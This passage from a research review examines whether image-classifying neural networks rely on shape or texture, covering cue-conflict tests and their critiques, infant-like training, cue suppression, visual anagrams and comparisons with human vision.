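Edges are also a special kind of shape information. The edge network was more accurate than the plain one on speckle noise (67.8% against 61.3%), but less accurate on frost and on pixelation (70.9% against 78.5%). Pixelation turns smooth contours into jagged steps, which may be particularly harmful to a network that depends on contours.

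Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, found a similar pattern with a different technique. They first took a network trained on recordings from an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness and so mostly records edges. They then trained a ResNet-34 on ordinary photographs to match both the correct labels and the first network's predictions. The ResNet-34 relied much more on shape than a standard one and resisted fine-grained noise better, but it lost a larger share of its accuracy under heavy pixelation. It was also less accurate on clean photographs, at 69.7% compared with 73.9% for the standard network. A preference for edges may therefore help against some kinds of corruption and hurt against others, a difference hidden by an average over 15 corruptions.

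### Shape bias across 48 networks

Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50s to see whether the more shape-biased ones coped better with unfamiliar images. Keeping the architecture fixed matters because some earlier correlations disappeared when they did so.

Shape bias showed no general relationship with accuracy on corrupted images. Among networks without adversarial training (training on images with tiny pixel changes chosen to cause mistakes), it was moderately linked to accuracy on drawings, cartoons and stylised pictures. Adversarially trained networks did best on such pictures and against adversarial attacks when their shape bias was around 50%, and did worse when it was much lower or higher.

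The link with drawings is unsurprising. It is harder to explain why only strongly texture-biased networks did significantly better than the rest on a collection of unaltered photographs that are especially hard for networks to classify.

These results are correlations, and the lack of a correlation doesn't prove that shape bias has no effect. A training method could make a network more robust by increasing its shape bias but less robust in some other way, and the two effects would cancel out. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude only that shape bias is not enough by itself, and that it may help in combination with other properties. Their adversarially trained networks were also very similar, since they used almost the same settings.

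### Training on what an infant might see

The strongest recent results in favour of shape come from *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025), which was presented at the Vision Sciences Society's meeting in May 2026. Babies have blurred vision, see little colour and detect only strong contrasts. The researchers combined decades of measurements of how human vision matures from birth to age 25, and altered a network's training images to follow the same course. In one version, each pass through the data represented two months of life. All tests used normal, sharp images.

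Blur follows the measured sharpness of vision at each age. Colour is a mixture of a grey copy of the picture and the original, where $S_t$ rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood:

$$I_t = (1 - S_t)\,I_{\text{grey}} + S_t\,I_{\text{colour}}$$

For contrast, the program breaks the picture into wave patterns ranging from coarse to fine, and removes every pattern weaker than a threshold. In early life the threshold is

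$$T_t = P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the strength of the strongest pattern, $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at age $t$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how severe the effect is at birth. At later ages the program lowers the threshold further. The strong patterns that survive mostly carry an object's overall form, while the weak ones carry much of its texture.

On a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. Infant-like training with the mildest settings raised these to 70% and 65.0%, so a large rise in shape bias doesn't always reduce accuracy. The everyday categories probably help, because recognising a dog depends less on texture than recognising its breed does. Intermediate settings gave a shape bias of 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and the most severe settings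 gave a shape bias of 90%.

Lu and colleagues also trained networks with only some of the three changes. Contrast alone gave a shape bias of 73%, while blur alone gave 41%, only a little above the ordinary network. When they shuffled the infant-like and adult-like images instead of presenting them in order of simulated age, the network made fewer shape-based choices.

The intermediate version was also much more robust. Under severe noise, blur and weather effects, its accuracy was about twice the ordinary network's. Under one standard adversarial attack, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for the ordinary network. Contrast was again the most important of the three changes. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) describes similar gains in robustness for networks trained without labels on videos that went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp.

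Shape bias and robustness rise together here, as they did with SIN, but again the robustness could have come directly from the variety of the training images, which were degraded in many ways. This would explain the improvement on blurred images well, since the network was trained on them. It is a less obvious explanation for noise, which was not part of the training. The shuffled network offers a way to separate the two explanations, because it was trained on the same range of degraded images but came out less shape-biased. If it proved just as robust as the network trained in order, shape bias would be an unlikely cause.

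The researchers also tested whether the networks could recognise shapes hidden in scenes, such as a familiar outline formed by objects in a landscape. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, one trained on stylised images in 14.3%, and the most shape-biased of the infant-trained networks in 36.2%. The network trained on stylised images therefore scores high on cue-conflict images but is still poor at recognising a shape from the arrangement of its parts.

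## Does the test show what networks rely on, and how do newer models compare with people?

The 1,200 cue-conflict images became the standard test of texture bias, and most later studies assumed that a network choosing the texture class relies on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that the images are skewed towards texture, that the experiment nudged people towards shape, and that a choice between two conflicting cues is a poor measure of what a network needs to classify an ordinary photograph.

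### What the conflict images contain

Style transfer carries over colours and fragments of contour along with the surface pattern, so one complaint is that the textures in these images are not pure. Burgert and colleagues give the example of a boat with the texture of a chair, which a network might label "chair" because it detects a piece of a chair's outline.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of such leakage. It compared how well networks recognised each class in the conflict images, in silhouettes and in edge drawings. Classes whose shapes were easy to recognise in the conflict images also tended to be easy in edge drawings, but not in silhouettes. The "shape" in the test therefore seems to be mostly edges, not the overall outline. How well networks recognised the textures was also partly correlated with how well they recognised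 the pure shapes, which should not happen if the textures contain no shape.

Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in a sample of the images. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.73 for shape but 0.29 for texture. At 0.29, two people would choose the same texture class only about a third of the time if people used all 16 classes equally often. The observers in the original study recognised nearly all the textures when shown alone, so the ambiguity probably arises when style transfer combines them with another object.

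Another criticism is that style transfer covers the whole picture, so the texture class fills the frame while the shape class occupies only part of it. CNNs pool evidence from all positions, which gives texture an advantage. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on the original study's texture-filled silhouettes, which had plain backgrounds.

A newer experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) wrapped computer models of objects in the textures of other objects and left the background black. When only the outline conveyed shape, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture bias of 44%, against 78% in the original test. The categories and textures also differed, so the background may not explain the whole drop, but ResNet-50's preference for texture clearly depends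 a good deal on how the images are made.

Burgert and colleagues' last complaint is that people answered by clicking on icons that were silhouettes, so someone unsure might have picked the icon that matched the outline. This probably had only a small effect, because people in Cutler and colleagues' experiment pressed keys instead and still named the shape correctly in 87% of the outline-only images when told to go by shape, but the texture in only 56% when told to go by texture.

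### Weakening one cue at a time

In place of conflict images, Burgert and colleagues propose cue suppression, which means weakening one kind of information in an ordinary photograph and measuring how much accuracy falls. They took 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories, and made four altered versions of each:

- To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
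- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.
- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide.

Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of class names, with a "not clear" button for pictures they could not recognise. The score is relative accuracy:

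$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy on the altered pictures}}{\text{accuracy on the originals}}$$

A standard ResNet-50, for example, recognised 95.4% of the originals and had a relative accuracy of 0.28 on the 6 × 6 shuffle, so it recognised about 26% of those pictures. The table includes two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, which cut a picture into patches and use attention to combine information between them. ViT does this over the whole picture, while Swin does it mostly within limited windows. CLIP is a vision transformer that learned by matching pictures with their captions.

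| Viewer | Texture smoothed | Colour removed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| ViT | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Swin | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CLIP | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, because the 6 × 6 shuffle reduced accuracy by far the most. But the shuffle is also a stronger alteration than the filter. By their measurements, it leaves only 18% of the shape, while the filter leaves about 52% of the texture. If they had removed four-fifths of the texture too, accuracy might have fallen much further. It is hard to remove that much texture without also removing shape, because a stronger blur that leaves 35% of the texture destroys a third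 of the shape.

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling also creates false edges where unrelated tiles meet. These edges may account for some of ResNet-50's losses. Brendel and Bethge's BagNets classified most ImageNet photographs correctly from patches only 33 pixels wide, so a 37-pixel tile must still contain much useful information.

Comparisons between people and networks are safer, since both were tested on the same altered pictures. When the texture was smoothed, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20%. Burgert and colleagues' own data therefore support the part of the original finding that says this network depends on texture more than people do.

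#### Preference and reliance

The two tests also measure different things, preference and reliance. Suppose a network can recognise a cat equally well from its fur or its outline, but classifies by fur whenever the two conflict. Its shape bias would be 0%, a complete preference for texture, yet it wouldn't rely on texture, because it would lose no accuracy if the fur disappeared. Burgert and colleagues draw this distinction and suggest that a network may choose a cue in a conflict because it is more conspicuous rather than more useful. A ResNet-50 can therefore choose texture in 78% of conflicts and still classify images fairly well when the texture is smoothed. Their title overstates their finding, because "bias" in the original study meant preference, and they measured reliance.

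The results also do not contradict what Geirhos and colleagues proposed. Burgert and colleagues argue against the idea that CNNs are "inherently" biased towards texture, but Geirhos and colleagues attributed the bias to the training data and reversed it by changing the data. They hypothesised that texture matters more than "global object shapes", so local shape could still matter a great deal.

Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on medical and aerial images and found further evidence that the training data affect what a network relies on. Removing colour especially hurt the medical networks, and smoothing the texture hurt the aerial networks more than those trained on ordinary photographs. Fields and housing estates have no characteristic outline from above, so it makes sense to rely on texture to recognise them.

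### Local edges without global shape

An experiment from 2018 helps to reconcile the two accounts. Baker and colleagues found that VGG-19 had the correct class among its top five guesses for 20 out of 40 black silhouettes, but that its mistakes were odd. One silhouette was a bear whose outline they had simplified to mostly straight lines. The network's top five guesses included a warplane, a stretcher and a studio couch, which look nothing like a bear but have straight edges.

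Baker and colleagues then rearranged the parts of six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised, keeping most of the small curves and corners intact. The correct class was still among the network's first five guesses for five of the six. People named about 95% of intact silhouettes correctly, but only 23% of the rearranged ones when they saw them for one second, and 37% with unlimited time. When the researchers instead gave the original silhouettes a jagged, sawtooth edge, the network failed to recognise them, while people had no difficulty.

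The striking contrast with people suggests that VGG-19 used short stretches of contour much more than the overall form. But the comparison used only six silhouettes, and the arrangement of the parts had some effect on the network, which gave the correct class a probability 2.26 times higher on average when the silhouette was intact.

A network like this could produce both sets of results. Cutting a picture into small tiles breaks many of the short contours it depends on, and larger tiles break fewer. Style transfer may have a similar effect to the sawtooth edge, because it redraws the cat's contours with creases from the elephant's skin but leaves the outline clear to a person. It also adds bits of contour from the texture class. The network would then often choose the texture class even if it used local shape as well as surface pattern. Surface pattern must still play some part, since ResNet-50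 recognised an elephant from a plain patch of skin.

### Problems with the score

Kim and colleagues also criticise how the original test calculates shape bias. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that recognises 80% and 20%, although the second makes far more use of both cues. Shape bias may also rise only because a network has become worse at recognising texture.

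They demonstrated this by gradually reducing the numerical precision of ResNet weights from 32 bits to 2. Accuracy on ImageNet fell, but shape bias on the original images rose. On Kim and colleagues' own images, recognition of both shape and texture got worse, as one would expect from a damaged network.

The original test also includes only a short list of classes. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second for a picture, but "rabbit" is not on the list, the test records "cat" and the network gets credit for recognising a cat.

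Restricting the list of classes probably did not create the texture bias. Kim and colleagues report that, with a restricted list, ImageNet-trained CNNs recognised on average 20% of the shapes and 30% of the textures in the original images. With all 1,000 classes allowed, the figures were 4% and 21%. Texture accounts for 60% of the correct answers with the restricted list and 84% with the full one, so the restriction seems to make the preference look smaller. The bigger worry is that, with figures this low, the score depends on the minority of images that the networks could recognise at all.

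#### A replacement test

Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents shape and texture in separate images. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten recognised mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. They collected 300 pictures of each, then removed the texture from the first group and the shape from the second. People agreed much more about these images, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

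The score uses the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all its classes. If $r_i$ is that position for image $i$ and there are $N$ images, the network's sensitivity to a cue is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

If the correct class ranks first for one image, second for another and fourth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58. Kim and colleagues report shape and texture sensitivity separately, and define texture preference as texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two.

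ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.49 on the new images, compared with 0.77 on the old ones. The older figure could still be right, because the new images contain no conflict between shape and texture. A score near 0.5 means ResNet-50 recognises clocks by shape about as well as it recognises strawberries by texture. It doesn't predict which cue ResNet-50 would use to classify a clock covered with a strawberry's surface. Kim and colleagues also chose classes and images that make the two cues about equally recognisable, so a balanced score is partly a result of the design.

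Measuring sensitivity to shape and texture separately is more informative. Among ResNet-50s with different training, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were more sensitive to both. On the original images, higher accuracy went with texture preference when only the training varied, as Gavrikov and Keuper had found, but with shape preference when only the architecture varied. On the new images, higher accuracy went with shape preference in both cases.

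The tests also give different results for adversarial training. It strongly increased ResNet-50's preference for shape on the original images but had no significant effect on preference on the new ones. It also did not make the networks better at recognising either cue on the new images. Adversarially trained networks may therefore look shape-biased mainly because they respond less to texture.

### Newer models and the arrangement of parts

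CLIP scores almost the same as people on Burgert and colleagues' measure. Its relative accuracy is 0.95 with smoothed texture and 0.76 with the 6 × 6 shuffle, compared with 0.98 and 0.76 for people. The transformer architecture alone doesn't explain this, because the plain ViT does no better on the shuffle than ConvNeXtV2, a CNN (0.64 against 0.65). Modern training doesn't always bring a network close to people either, since EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two compact CNNs, scored only 0.24 and 0.22.

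Results for such models are less clear on the original conflict images. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on about two billion captioned pictures, and three of DINOv2, which was trained on pictures without labels or captions. All six models had a statistically significant preference for shape on the new images, but only the three DINOv2 models and one OpenCLIP model did on the original ones.

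A model may score highly on shuffled pictures either because it can work out how the pieces fit together or because it ignores their arrangement. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *When Models See Wholes*, used visual anagrams to distinguish these possibilities. A visual anagram is a pair of pictures made from exactly the same patches, arranged to show a different object in each, so a model that ignores the arrangement cannot get both right.

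Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models. Vision transformers trained without labels or with captions did well on the anagrams, while CNNs and vision transformers trained on class labels did badly, even when their ordinary accuracy was the same. Models that did well also tended to be more robust to noise. Their deeper layers kept information about each patch's position, while attention combined the content of distant patches. When the researchers removed the influence of other patches in the middle layers, the anagram score fell sharply.

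*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper from the chip company BrainChip, argues that texture bias is rooted in the design of feed-forward CNNs and that more data or augmentation will not remove it. If this means that CNNs will always prefer texture to shape, it conflicts with the ResNet-50 that reached a shape bias of 81% after training on Stylized-ImageNet. The claim is more plausible if it concerns global arrangement, since the label-trained CNNs failed the anagram test. But the label-trained transformers failed too, so CNN design cannot be the whole explanation. Testing CNNs trained with captions or without labels would better separate the effects of design and training.

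### Shading and silhouettes

Texture-filled silhouettes show an object's outline but leave out shading and the shadows that one part of the object casts on another, which people also use to judge its shape. Cutler and colleagues tested how much these cues matter with 100 computer models of objects such as elephants, mugs and bathtubs, each seen from 12 angles and covered with 100 different textures. They made every image with and without shading, and compared 125 students with five networks: ViT, Swin and three ResNet-50s. One ResNet-50 had standard training, one had trained on ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet together, and one had trained on blurred photographs.

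Without shading, the networks on average chose the correct shape in 35% of images and the correct texture in 27%. With shading, they chose shape in 46% and texture in 19%, and all five favoured shape. People's accuracy on shape rose only from 87% to 92%, so the networks gained more but remained far behind. Even if every texture answer had counted as a correct shape answer, no network would have matched people. The special training made little difference. With shading, the standard ResNet-50 had a texture bias of 31%, compared with 28% and 30% for the two specially trained versions.

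People and networks also seem to use shading differently. People were right 95% of the time about objects seen from a typical angle, with or without shading. For objects seen from an unusual angle, such as from behind, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. This makes sense if people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form when the outline is not enough. Shading helped the networks more at typical angles, where their accuracy rose by 12 points, than at unusual ones, where it rose by 8. Cutler and colleagues suggest that the networks use shading as just another surface feature, which helps most when the picture resembles their training photographs.

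When they retrained only ViT's last layer to name these shapes, its accuracy on the shaded images rose from 62% to over 95%. The network evidently already contained much of the information it needed, as Hermann and colleagues had found for older CNNs. But the same 100 objects appeared in both training and testing, so this result is weak evidence of how well ViT would recognise new ones.

The largest comparison with people appeared in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues tested more than 200 networks with widely differing designs and training methods, according to the Swiss newspaper report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (Südostschweiz, 2026). They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories to separate the visual cues. Some pictures became black silhouettes, some showed only a texture such as fur, and others filled the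 frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but destroyed the usual outline.

No network fully reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across these conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when shown only silhouettes. Plain silhouettes are rare in photo collections, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap, as it may have in the 2018 experiments. But the gap persisted across networks trained in a much wider range of ways than the four ImageNet-trained CNNs tested in 2018.
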